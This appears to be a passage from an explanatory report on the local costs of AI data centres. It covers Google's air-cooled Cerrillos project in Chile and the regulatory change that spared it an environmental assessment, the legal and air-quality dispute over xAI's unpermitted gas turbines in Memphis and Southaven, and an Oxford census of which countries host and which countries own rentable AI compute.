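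The extra electricity goes to the compressor. Heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones, so the refrigerant has to be hotter than whatever is cooling it. On a dry 32°C afternoon, evaporation can cool water to nearly 19°C. An air-cooled chiller has to release its heat into the 32°C air, so its compressor has to work harder to bring the refrigerant to a higher temperature. The difference shrinks in cool weather, when the outside air can do much of the cooling.

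For example, suppose servers give off 50 MW of heat. If a water-cooled chiller moves six units of heat for each unit of electricity, it needs 8.3 MW. An air-cooled one that moves four units needs 12.5 MW. Over a day, air cooling uses an extra 100,000 kWh, raising the site's electricity use by about 7%, but avoids evaporating about 2 million litres of water.

Generating the extra electricity also uses water, which offsets part of this saving. At the GPT-3 estimate's rate of 3.65 litres per kWh, it would consume 365,000 litres, less than a fifth of what the site saves. The true figure for Chile is probably lower, because solar and wind farms, which use very little water, supply much of its electricity. Air cooling is usually the better choice in a dry valley with plenty of solar power, but it increases the site's electricity use, and residents near a fossil-fuelled plant might disagree that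 it is better.

### How much water was at stake

Most accounts of the first project give its water use as 169 litres per second, which is 14.6 million litres a day or 5.3 billion litres a year. The figure is a maximum. GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, which reprints an article from the newspaper El Mercurio, describes it as the flow that Google had acquired rights to, and Google used it as the highest pumping rate in its groundwater model.

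Some press accounts say the data centre would use 7.6 million litres of water a day. Columbia Political Review says Google planned to use this amount, but cites no document. In 2023 The Guardian reported the same figure for a data centre that Google planned in Uruguay, so the accounts of Cerrillos may have confused the two projects. The figure is therefore not reliable as Google's forecast for Cerrillos.

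The heat a data centre must shed gives a better estimate of how much water it could use. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. The new Cerrillos project will have a 120 MW substation, and a site that ran at that level all day and shed all its heat by evaporation would lose 4.3 million litres a day. Evaporating the full 169 litres per second would take roughly 410 MW. The first design may have had a different electrical capacity, and it would have needed extra water to flush out minerals. Even so, Google probably held rights to much more water than it expected to use on an average day.

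Google's existing data centre in Quilicura, in the north of Santiago, uses water for cooling. Google reported that the centre consumed 461 million litres in 2024, according to GDA.

| | Litres per second | Million litres per day | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Cerrillos project | 169 | 14.6 | Maximum under Google's water rights |
| Press figure for Cerrillos | 88 | 7.6 | Reported as planned use, source unclear |
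| A 120 MW site with evaporative cooling | 49 | 4.3 | Estimated evaporation at full load |
| Google's Quilicura site, 2024 | 15 | 1.3 | Consumption reported by Google |

Households and farms also use the aquifer. If a person uses 170 litres a day at home, the maximum flow would supply about 86,000 people, close to the population of Cerrillos. The press figure would supply 45,000, and the Quilicura data centre's consumption about 7,500. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) originally put the project's water use at more than a thousand times that of the municipality's residents, a unit error she later corrected. At 10,000 cubic metres per hectare each year, the maximum flow would irrigate about 530 hectares of farmland, and Quilicura's consumption about 46. Google compares Quilicura's water consumption to that of a golf course, which is about right.

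The first project could have been a very large new water user near the local wells, although it would have been a small one across the whole Santiago basin if its water use had resembled Quilicura's. Residents had good reason to base their case on the maximum, since the law would have allowed Google to pump that much.

In a headline on 5 September 2026, El Mercurio said that Chilean data centres do not use much water "for now". The article's sources are mostly in the industry. The head of the trade association said that no data centre installed in the past five years consumes water permanently, and Microsoft said that it uses none for cooling in Chile. But FIMA, an environmental group, also told the newspaper that water cooling was becoming less common in the projects under assessment, and it credited the communities that had raised the alarm. The claim is therefore credible for new sites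 and compatible with the fears of 2019, when the Cerrillos plan still relied on wells.

Andrés Díaz, an engineer at Diego Portales University, pointed out to the newspaper that these figures leave out the water that power stations use. An annual total also doesn't show the summer peak, when evaporative cooling uses the most water and everyone else is short of it. Monthly figures for each site would show the operator's real demand and how it changes in a drought.

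Google's switch to air cooling doesn't guarantee that the water will stay underground. Chilean water rights are property that companies can buy and sell. Unless Google gives up its rights or leaves them unused, another company could pump the same water.

### A new design and a higher threshold

The new data centre will have 63 air-cooled chillers, a 120 MW substation and 44 emergency diesel generators, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Parra, 2026). If it used 120 MW all year, it would consume about 1.05 TWh of electricity, a little over 1% of Chile's total. This is an upper limit, because operators rarely use all their capacity.

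Google will build the project in four phases on 23 hectares and store 695.9 tonnes of diesel (about 814,000 litres) there, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026). Diesel generators typically burn 0.25 to 0.3 litres per kWh, so this fuel would run all the site's generators at full power for about a day.

Until January 2026, this much diesel would have required an environmental assessment. Chilean law does not list data centres as a type of project that needs one, but a data centre can need one because of something it contains. The first Cerrillos project needed one because of its high-voltage power line, and others because of their diesel. One data centre was assessed because it planned to store 287 tonnes of diesel when the limit was 80, according to its permit (SEA, 2025). Another, in Quilicura, with 30 generators and 765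 tonnes of diesel, was also assessed (SEA, 2025).

The environment ministry's Decree 17 of 2025, which took effect on publication, on 21 January 2026, changed both triggers. Roa Núñez reports that it raised the limit for stored fuel from 80 to 1,000 tonnes. Previously, all power lines above 23 kilovolts needed an assessment, but now only those longer than 2 km do. The new Cerrillos project has about 700 tonnes of diesel and a 400-metre line, so it is below both limits.

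Power plants above 3 MW need an environmental assessment, and the generators at Cerrillos add up to 120.25 MW. OhMyGeek! reports that SEA decided not to count them because they will run only as a backup. This is hard to reconcile with SEA's own January guidance on data centres, which, according to a summary by the law firm Carey, lists emergency and backup generators above 3 MW among the things that could make a project subject to assessment. The dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis also involves how regulators classify generators on a company's own site.

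SEA issued its decision on 16 October 2026, and national media reported it three days later (BioBioChile, *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental*, 2026). The decision is not a building permit, and Google still has to follow environmental law and obtain its other permits. But the company avoids environmental assessment, the only procedure in which one authority would examine the whole project and could require Google to compensate for its effects.

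### Was the rule written for data centres?

In August 2026 MOSACAT, the Latin American Observatory of Environmental Conflicts (OLCA) and several partners, including a law clinic at the University of Virginia, asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. In their letter, which Roa Núñez quotes, they point out that the decree multiplied four storage limits by between 12 and 83 but left the limits for producing, disposing of and reusing the same substances unchanged. Data centres store fuel but do not produce, dispose of or reuse it. They conclude that the government changed precisely the rule that had brought this industry into the system.

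The timing supports them, because SEA published its data-centre guidance in the same week as the decree, under a government that was promoting the industry. But the new limits apply to every business that stores these substances, not only data centres, and the letter does not show that Google or anyone else asked for the change.

SEA's *Criterio de Evaluación en el SEIA* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to help the public understand data centres and to tell developers more clearly when a project needs an assessment. There is also a reasonable case for changing the old rule, because the amount of diesel a data centre stores is a poor indicator of its effect on its surroundings. Under that rule, a small site with a lot of fuel needed an assessment, while a larger one could in principle avoid it with less fuel and a low-voltage connection.

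However, the government relaxed this poor indicator without adding a better one. Chile could require an assessment above a certain electrical capacity, say 20 MW, or a certain flow of water. Under the current rules, even a water-cooled data centre might avoid an assessment if it stored less than 1,000 tonnes of diesel, stood close to a substation and had no other feature that triggers one. The air-cooled Cerrillos project is better for the aquifer than the one the court stopped, but the new rules did not require Google to use air cooling.

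### What residents object to now

MOSACAT's objections have moved from groundwater to diesel spills, exhaust fumes, noise and heat. Google hasn't built anything yet, so these harms are predictions, and some are more plausible than others.

Emergency generators run rarely, mostly during tests and power cuts, but 44 running at once would emit a lot of pollution in a city whose air is already poor. A large diesel spill is unlikely in any given year, and good tanks and barriers reduce the risk considerably, but a spill could be serious above an aquifer that people drink from.

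The new cooling method produces hot air and noise. A cooling tower releases most of its heat as water vapour, whereas an air-cooled chiller uses large fans to blow hot air out of the site. At full capacity, 120 MW spread over 23 hectares is about 520 watts per square metre, more than twice the average sunlight on the same land. Wind would dilute this heat quickly, so modelling is needed to estimate how much warmer the nearby streets would become. People closest to the site would be most affected. Julio Santander, a neighbourhood leader who moved into the former athletes' village of the 2023 Pan American Games, told Parra that developers are building homes closer and closer to the site.

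An assessment would have had to address these questions. Instead, MOSACAT asked the regional government to pay for an independent study when it and OLCA appeared before the regional council's environment committee in November, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). If the government agrees, taxpayers will pay for information that a developer would normally have to provide.

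According to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*, the mayor of Puente Alto, Matías Toledo, asked SEA in November whether a data centre planned there would need an assessment, and said he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos.

People in Cerrillos can use Google's services equally well wherever the servers are, so the local benefits are the construction work, the few permanent jobs and any payments to the municipality. Google and its customers get most of the other benefits.

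### How researchers interpret the conflict

Sebastián Lehuedé's *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence* (2024) examines two cases, MOSACAT and Indigenous opposition to lithium mining in the Atacama Desert. He argues that both groups developed their own ethics from people's everyday relationship with water and other elements, and that this ethics can complement the numerical approach of most work on sustainable AI. A company's figure for litres of water per kilowatt-hour may satisfy an auditor, but it doesn't measure what a well or a wetland means to the people who live beside it.

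Google has removed groundwater use from its design, but MOSACAT still objects. This fits Lehuedé's view that the group cared about how outsiders treat the place where its members live, and that the volume of water was only one part of that. A sceptic would answer that the group opposes any data centre in Cerrillos and finds new reasons as Google deals with the old ones. The evidence fits both interpretations. But the municipality and thirteen residents dropped their lawsuits once the design changed, so some opponents were objecting to the volume of water.

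Tironi and Albornoz (2025) studied Santiago more broadly. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites their account of how data centres conflict with local hydrology and other social uses of water. Their approach draws attention to the whole basin. Officials assessed the first Cerrillos project with a model of the wells within about 1 km. That model is suitable for finding out whose well drops, but not for deciding whether Santiago has enough water for another 34 data centres, the number Parra gives for projects planned across Chile.

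MOSACAT concludes that the state is completely subordinate to corporations. The refusal of public participation, the water agency's change of position within a week and the decree all support a weaker version of this claim. The court case does not fit it, because a single resident who had moved away, with no lawyer speaking for her at the hearing, stopped a project that Google, SEA and the water agency had all defended. The new procedure gives someone like her far fewer chances to intervene. The complaint in the letter to the Inter-American Commission is that SEA bases its decision on what the developer submits, notifies only the developer and gives nobody else standing to challenge the result.

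### Querétaro and Aragon

Residents of Querétaro, the dry Mexican region where Valdivia did her fieldwork, have had less information than those of Cerrillos. LET's *De México a Irlanda, crece la oposición al frenesí mundial*, by a research group at Mexico's national university, summarises an October 2025 New York Times investigation of the region's data centres. The state's director of industrial development, Alejandro Sterling, said he had signed a confidentiality agreement that prevented him from giving information to communities. Companies also operate through subsidiaries or contractors, so people may not know whose data centre they live next to. Microsoft, for example, used a firm called Ascenty.

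Villages in the area have long water shortages and power cuts. In Viborillas, neighbours share the $60 cost of a water tanker. Residents noticed that the problems coincided with the opening of a Microsoft complex. Microsoft replied that it had investigated thoroughly and found no sign that its sites were responsible. The region's supply was already unreliable, so the timing proves little, but the companies have site-level records of water and electricity use that would help to settle the matter. Sterling, who doesn't have to pay for the tanker, called the shortages happy problems and the price of progress.

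In Aragon, a dry region of north-eastern Spain, the public had figures to debate before the regional government made its decision. The Guardian and the investigative group SourceMaterial reported in 2025 that Amazon's three proposed data centres there had licences for an estimated 755,720 cubic metres of water a year. That is about 24 litres per second, or a seventh of the maximum for the first Cerrillos project. In December 2024 Amazon also asked to increase water use at its three existing sites by 48%, citing the higher temperatures and more frequent heatwaves that climate change would bring. Climate change, which SEA had left out at Cerrillos, can raise a data centre's demand for water just as the supply falls.

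Publishing figures did not convince opponents in Aragon that the process was fair, and they accused Amazon of rushing its application through over Christmas. But they could dispute a specific request while the government was considering it, whereas residents in Querétaro had to infer the effects from dry taps. The second Cerrillos project is unusual because Google's filing is detailed, giving the number of chillers and the amount of diesel to a tenth of a tonne, but the procedure gives residents no formal opportunity to respond.

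## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Google's new project in Cerrillos avoided an environmental assessment partly because officials did not count its backup generators. In the United States, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, avoided air permits because regulators accepted that its gas turbines were mobile and temporary. The turbines power data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, a majority-Black city. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines. On 30 October a federal judge ruled that these are not mobile sources but has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

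### Two data centres and a state border

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Local officials had negotiated with xAI in private for months before the announcement. The chronology in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* comes from lawyers who represent the NAACP, but aerial photographs support its turbine counts.

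Residents noticed gas turbines at the first site, Colossus 1, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The county health department had no permits on file for them. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but in April photographs showed 35 at the site. The mayor said only 15 were running. Thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running. After the NAACP threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines, and in July the department approved the permit for the other 15.

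xAI built Colossus 2 in Whitehaven, in south-west Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border. It put the power plant on the other side, in Southaven, where Mississippi's regulator was in charge. An affiliate bought the site, a former power station, on 16 July 2025. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an xAI executive wrote to the regulator about the turbines on 25 July, the regulator replied on 29 July, and the first three were on site by 1 August. There were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January.

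xAI most likely chose this arrangement for speed. A large new grid connection often takes years, while a turbine on a trailer can start within weeks. xAI boasted on its website that construction was "outpacing every estimate". The company built Colossus mainly to train and run its own models, so the site is missing from counts of computing capacity that cover only public cloud services.

### Who lives nearby

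The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP. One NAACP member, a nurse who rents less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs to sleep through the noise. Other residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise. xAI and SpaceX call several of its claims legally flawed, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

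About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black, close to the Mississippi average of about 38%. In neighbouring Horn Lake, more than half are. The NAACP compares the area with the whole country, where the share is much lower. Southaven's county, DeSoto, is among the better-off in Mississippi, so the description of a disadvantaged Black community living with the pollution fits Boxtown much better than Southaven.

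Air quality was already poor across the area. Monitors in Memphis and DeSoto County have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years, although DeSoto officially still meets it. The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto and Shelby County, which includes Memphis, an F for ozone in 2024. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America has named Memphis an "asthma capital" because of its emergency visits and deaths from asthma. Most of these problems predate the turbines, so they are evidence that residents are vulnerable to more pollution, but not that xAI has made them ill.

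### Does a turbine on a trailer need a permit?

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. A plant like this one counts as major if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The company has to model the effect on local air, the public can comment, and the regulator sets limits that reflect the best available pollution controls. Each state writes a plan for applying these rules. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it.

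Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources. In July 2025, the state regulator told xAI that the turbines were mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP replies that the plan has no exemption for temporary equipment and that mobile sources are vehicles such as trucks and trains, which pollute as they move. The plaintiffs say each turbine weighs over 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long (Greenberg Traurig, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*). The turbines stand on concrete pads, surrounded by gas lines and transformers.

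In January 2026 the EPA issued new emission standards for stationary turbines, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that a turbine on a trailer can "still be considered stationary". The previous standards already defined stationary turbines in nearly the same words. Campaigners took the EPA's statement as proof that xAI had never had a loophole, but it doesn't settle the case, because emission standards and construction permits are separate requirements.

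The same rule also eased requirements for temporary turbines. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) describes a new category for turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. These may emit nitrogen oxides at up to 25 parts per million, compared with 15 for a heavily used permanent turbine of the size xAI uses, and they need no annual performance test. The law firm Clark Hill titled its notice to clients about the rule *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). A further exemption, for portable turbines that count as "nonroad engines", will not be available until the EPA writes standards for them, according to *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* by Trinity Consultants, which also handled xAI's correspondence with Mississippi about its turbines.

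In the same month, xAI applied for a permit to install 41 permanent turbines at Southaven. Hundreds of residents attended a hearing in February, where nobody spoke in favour. The state approved the permit on 10 March, and opponents have appealed. The NAACP's federal lawsuit, filed on 14 April, concerns the 27 temporary turbines that had no permit.

xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reported 57 by mid-May. By October there were 69, according to Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. The permanent turbines were late, so the state let some of the temporary ones run for another five months. That takes them past the 12-month limit that had been one of its two reasons for exempting them.

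### The Justice Department takes xAI's side

Congress allowed citizens to sue to enforce the Clean Air Act when the government doesn't. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case and have it dismissed. It argued that the executive branch controls the enforcement of federal law, including any decision not to enforce it, and that the lawsuit threatened national security.

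For its second argument, national security, the Justice Department relied on Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Stanley called Grok's continued operation a matter of "paramount national security" and said the model had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Grok is one of four AI models that support critical operations on classified military networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*.

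This is evidence that the military uses Grok, but the military could presumably keep using it if xAI lost part of its power supply, because running a finished model for one customer takes far less computing than training new models and serving the public. Stanley argued more convincingly that limits on energy or reserve capacity could hold back future tools. Judge Debra Brown found the security argument irrelevant to whether the government could end the lawsuit. The argument could matter more to the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues, because judges weigh the public interest before granting one.

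The courts have mostly ruled for the NAACP since then:

- The government appealed in September, before Brown had issued a written ruling. The appeals court refused to pause the case, and Brown later called the appeal premature.
- On 19 October Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it had no power to dismiss it. Under the Act, the government can block a citizen suit by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently, which the EPA had not done.
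- On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request for dismissal. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP has the right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits are constitutional.

On 23 October the government filed a claim within the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case cannot continue over its objection.

xAI's best remaining argument may be that it relied on the regulator. Brown accepted that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its position but held that this did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Reliance on a regulator's letter could still persuade a judge to reduce the penalties.

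Those penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting from 1 August 2025 until the October ruling would cost up to about $57 million, or 0.3% of the $20 billion xAI plans to invest in Mississippi. The money would go to the US Treasury, not the plant's neighbours. An order to stop the turbines or fit better controls would therefore matter much more to both sides than the fine.

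### How turbine exhaust becomes smog and fine particles

Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are the main pollutants in the dispute. They cause most of their harm after leaving the turbine, through reactions in the air:

1. In the heat of the flame, nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine to form nitric oxide (NO).
2. Outside, nitric oxide turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which irritates the airways.
3. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom. The atom joins an ordinary oxygen molecule to make ozone, the main gas in smog.
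4. Nitric oxide would normally destroy this ozone. But organic vapours from traffic, solvents and trees produce other compounds that use up the nitric oxide first, so ozone accumulates.

Some of the nitrogen dioxide also becomes nitric acid, which reacts with ammonia, much of it from farms, to form solid particles. These are a type of PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that travel deep into the lungs. Researchers have linked PM2.5 to heart attacks and early deaths. Turbines also emit some PM2.5 directly.

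The reactions that form ozone take time, so the highest ozone may occur many miles downwind. Close to the plant, fresh nitric oxide can even lower ozone. A monitor at the fence is therefore suited to measuring nitrogen dioxide but can miss much of the plant's contribution to smog.

Operators can reduce NOx in two main ways. Injecting water cools the flame, so less NOx forms. Selective catalytic reduction, which is more effective, adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. According to the NAACP, xAI put catalysts on the 14 smaller turbines in the lawsuit but only water injection on the 13 larger ones. These controls are substantial, but the turbines without catalysts account for 313 of the plant's 495 megawatts, or nearly two thirds of its capacity.

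### What the plant could emit and what people have measured

The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, along with 180 tons of PM2.5 and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are the plant's potential to emit, which regulators calculate by assuming that equipment runs at full capacity every hour of the year unless an enforceable limit prevents it.

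Actual emissions are usually lower than emissions at full capacity. A thermal image from 31 October 2025 showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running. A single image can't establish average use, but if the 27 turbines ran at half their capacity on average, they would emit about 850 tons a year, more than three times the permit threshold of 250 tons. The plant would have to run at less than 15% of capacity to stay below that threshold.

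The emissions estimate has risen with the number of turbines. The plaintiffs now allege more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

There are fewer measurements of the air itself, and the main ones concern Colossus 1. A contractor hired by the city of Memphis sampled the air on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants tested. Campaigners objected that the tests left out ozone. Two days of sampling can detect a severe local problem but not a small rise in the annual average, the subject of most health research on fine particles.

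Researchers using NASA satellite data found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024, according to a TIME article that the Southern Environmental Law Center cites. Satellites can cover whole neighbourhoods for months, but they measure the gas in the entire column of air below them, and usually only in daytime. Weather or traffic could also cause a 3% change. The result is consistent with pollution from the turbines but is weak evidence that they caused the rise.

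The campaigners' main measurements are thermal images, which were very useful for checking the mayor's claim about how many turbines were running but detect only heat. To measure the turbines' pollution, regulators would need continuous readings from the exhaust stacks and from downwind monitors that had been running before the plant opened.

### Putting a price on the damage

Without such readings, researchers estimate harm with models. A health-cost model has four steps:

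1. Emissions: estimate how many tons of each pollutant a source releases, and where.
2. Dispersion: use weather and chemistry to estimate how much the concentration rises in each place downwind.
3. Exposure: combine that rise with the number of people living there and with the extra risk of illness or death that medical studies have found.
4. Money: multiply the extra cases by a value for each, including a value for a death avoided.

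Suppose a plant raises average PM2.5 by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre for a million people, 9,000 of whom would die in a year without it. If each extra microgram per cubic metre raises the death rate by 0.7%, the plant causes about 3.2 extra deaths a year. At $12 million per death, the annual cost is about $38 million. Doctors could not tell which deaths the plant caused, and air monitors could not easily detect such a small rise.

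The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a study from Empower Analytics, which predicted that PM2.5 would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage if xAI ran more than 40 turbines at Southaven. The Center is a campaigning organization, but the size of the estimate is plausible.

Han, Wu, Li and colleagues applied the method to the whole country in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), using COBRA, an EPA model for this purpose. They estimated that US data centres could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year in 2030. Most of this cost comes from the power stations that supply the grid, so the people affected may live far from any data centre. The cost per household could be 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities than in the least affected.

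The result depends heavily on the first step. For backup generators in Virginia, Han and colleagues assumed that data centres emit 10% of what their permits allow, which gave a cost of $220–300 million a year. At the full permitted level, the cost would be ten times as high. The national figure also depends on how fast demand grows and which power stations meet it. The later steps add uncertainty about the risk from low levels of pollution and the value of a death avoided. The $20 billion figure indicates the scale of the damage, but dividing it by the number of data centres would not give the damage from Colossus, because xAI's turbines burn gas next to a large city, while the average data centre gets its power from a mix of distant sources.

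### Jobs, tax revenue and electricity bills

Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves says xAI's $20 billion investment will create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). He called it the largest economic development project in the state's history and warned that shutting down the turbines would cause immediate disruption. The state regulator says the temporary turbines comply with its rules. xAI has told the court that a shutdown would significantly disrupt its AI services, according to a local newspaper report relayed by the investment platform Webull.

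The point about electricity rates has some merit. If a company needs several hundred megawatts from the grid at short notice, the utility may have to build new plants and pass some of the cost on to all its customers. A company that generates its own power avoids this. But xAI could have done so with permits and with catalysts on every turbine, and starting without them only saved it time.

The exemption may not have saved xAI much time. Mississippi took 55 days to approve the permit for 41 turbines. If xAI had applied when it first wrote to the regulator in July 2025 and the state had worked as quickly, it would have had a permit by late September. Opponents complain that the approval came only three weeks after the public hearing, and a more careful review would have taken longer. Still, waiting for a permit would probably have delayed the plant from August by only some months, which makes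 it harder to argue that the investment depended on the exemption.

In August 2025, the Memphis city council decided to reserve 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. This partly compensates the residents most affected, but the city can share only its own revenue. People who live beside the Southaven power plant are in Mississippi, so they get the noise and exhaust from powering a data centre whose city taxes go to Memphis. Any local benefit for them has to come from what the plant itself pays in Mississippi.

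### Race, income and the choice of site

The Memphis case can't show whether US data centres are near poorer or Black communities more often than chance would predict. The largest concentration of the country's data centres is in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the highest household incomes in the US. Data centres therefore don't always go where people are poor, although that pattern could still hold for some types of facility or within particular regions.

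Whether Colossus counts as evidence of unequal siting also depends on the comparison area. It would count in a national comparison but might not in one within Memphis, where nearly two thirds of residents are Black and even a randomly picked site would often be in a majority-Black area. A good study would compare the chosen sites with others that had enough land, power and network connections. It would also use the population at the time of construction, since people move after a facility opens.

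Paul Mohai and Robin Saha did this kind of study on hazardous waste facilities in 2015 and found that companies had tended to put them in places that were already poorer and less white. Later moves by residents did not explain the pattern. The same may not be true of data centres, which many wealthy suburbs have welcomed for their tax revenue.

Past land use may influence where pollution falls more than present intentions do. xAI's gas plant stands on the site of an old power station, where the gas and electricity connections made it easier to start quickly. In many US cities, planners long ago put heavy industry beside Black neighbourhoods. A company that looks only for industrial land with good connections can therefore add to the pollution there without considering race. Studies that map only data centres would miss part of this effect, because Colossus 2 and the turbines that power it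 are in different cities.

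## Which countries host AI compute and which companies own it

Unlike xAI, most organisations that build or use AI rent their computing capacity (compute), and the owner is often a company from another country. A country can therefore supply the land, electricity and water for AI but have little say over who uses the chips.

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, researchers linked to Oxford University, have counted the world's rentable AI compute twice. They found that many more countries host it than own it.

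### How the Oxford researchers count

The first census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), covered six hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out their capacity. Three are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each divides its service into cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres named after a nearby city, and lists the chips customers can rent in each region. In October 2023, the researchers used these lists to record which regions offered any of five Nvidia chips. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips.

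They then separated chips suited to training from those suited only to inference. To run a finished model, a chip has to store the model's parameters, which are the numbers learned in training. To train the model, it also has to store a correction for each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory to run and, in a common set-up, at least 112 gigabytes to train. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has at most 32 gigabytes, so one chip can run this model but can't train it. Training also requires speed, because it repeats the calculation over an enormous amount of text. The A100 (2020) does the main arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as the V100, and the H100 (2023) about eight times as fast.

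The researchers classed the A100 and H100 as training chips and the V100 as an inference chip. This classification is a judgement about what is practical, and it changes over time. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, now collects similar data automatically. The OECD's *AI compute* adds a middle tier for chips that can adapt an existing model but not train a new one, and puts Nvidia's V100 there. The top tier includes both the six-year-old A100 and the B300, which is roughly eight times as fast, so a country can stay in that tier with only A100s.

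### Compute North, South and Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three groups by which AI chips the six companies rented out there. The United States, China and 15 other countries had training chips and formed the "Compute North". Another 13 had only V100s and formed the "Compute South". Every other country had none and was in the "Compute Desert".

The Compute North and South match the Global North and South less closely than their names suggest. India was in the Compute North. Switzerland was in the Compute South, and so was Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Belgium, Norway and the United Arab Emirates were in the Desert. Finland was too, although it hosts LUMI, a public supercomputer with 11,912 accelerators. The census didn't count LUMI because it isn't a commercial cloud and its chips come from AMD rather than Nvidia. The match is much closer for the world's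 poorer countries, almost all of which were in the Desert.

"Compute North vs. Compute South" argues that a country in the Compute North could require developers to pass an audit before training a model there, while one in the Compute South could control only which models run locally. But the paper's interviews weaken the first claim. Cloud experts said that developers can usually send training jobs to a distant country without losing much performance, which is partly why companies concentrate their best chips in a few American sites. If Sweden alone required an audit, most developers could train somewhere else. Governments have more influence over inference, because services such as voice assistants work better when the server is near the user.

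### The 2025 census

The second census, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies it covers have about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers found 225 cloud regions, and the 132 with accelerators were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips good enough for training, and the other nine had only inference chips.

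A New York Times article on the same data gives a count of 32 countries at the end of 2024 and lists who operates the regions. The NZ Herald republished the article in 2025.

| | Accelerator regions located there | Accelerator regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 (includes Swiss-based Exoscale) |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

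The zero results from the method, which covered only American, Chinese and European providers. American companies ran 63 of their 87 regions abroad, and Chinese companies ran 19 of their 39. Since European companies ran only six regions in total, foreign companies must have run at least 21 of the 27 in the EU.

Brazil was the only South American country with any of this compute, and South Africa the only African one. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s. Either the providers stopped offering these old chips there or the researchers changed which chips they counted. Argentina exports lithium and data work to the countries that lead in AI. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Córdoba, runs one of the country's most advanced AI computing centres in a converted university room. He told the Times that his best students regularly leave for countries where they can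 get chips.

People in a country without AI compute can rent it from abroad. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, does this, and its staff do most of their work in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster. Having to work around a slow connection is a handicap, but a much less serious one than having no access.

### Territory, ownership and chips

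Hawkins and colleagues break "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the accelerators. France does well on territory, less well on data centre ownership and badly on accelerator supply.

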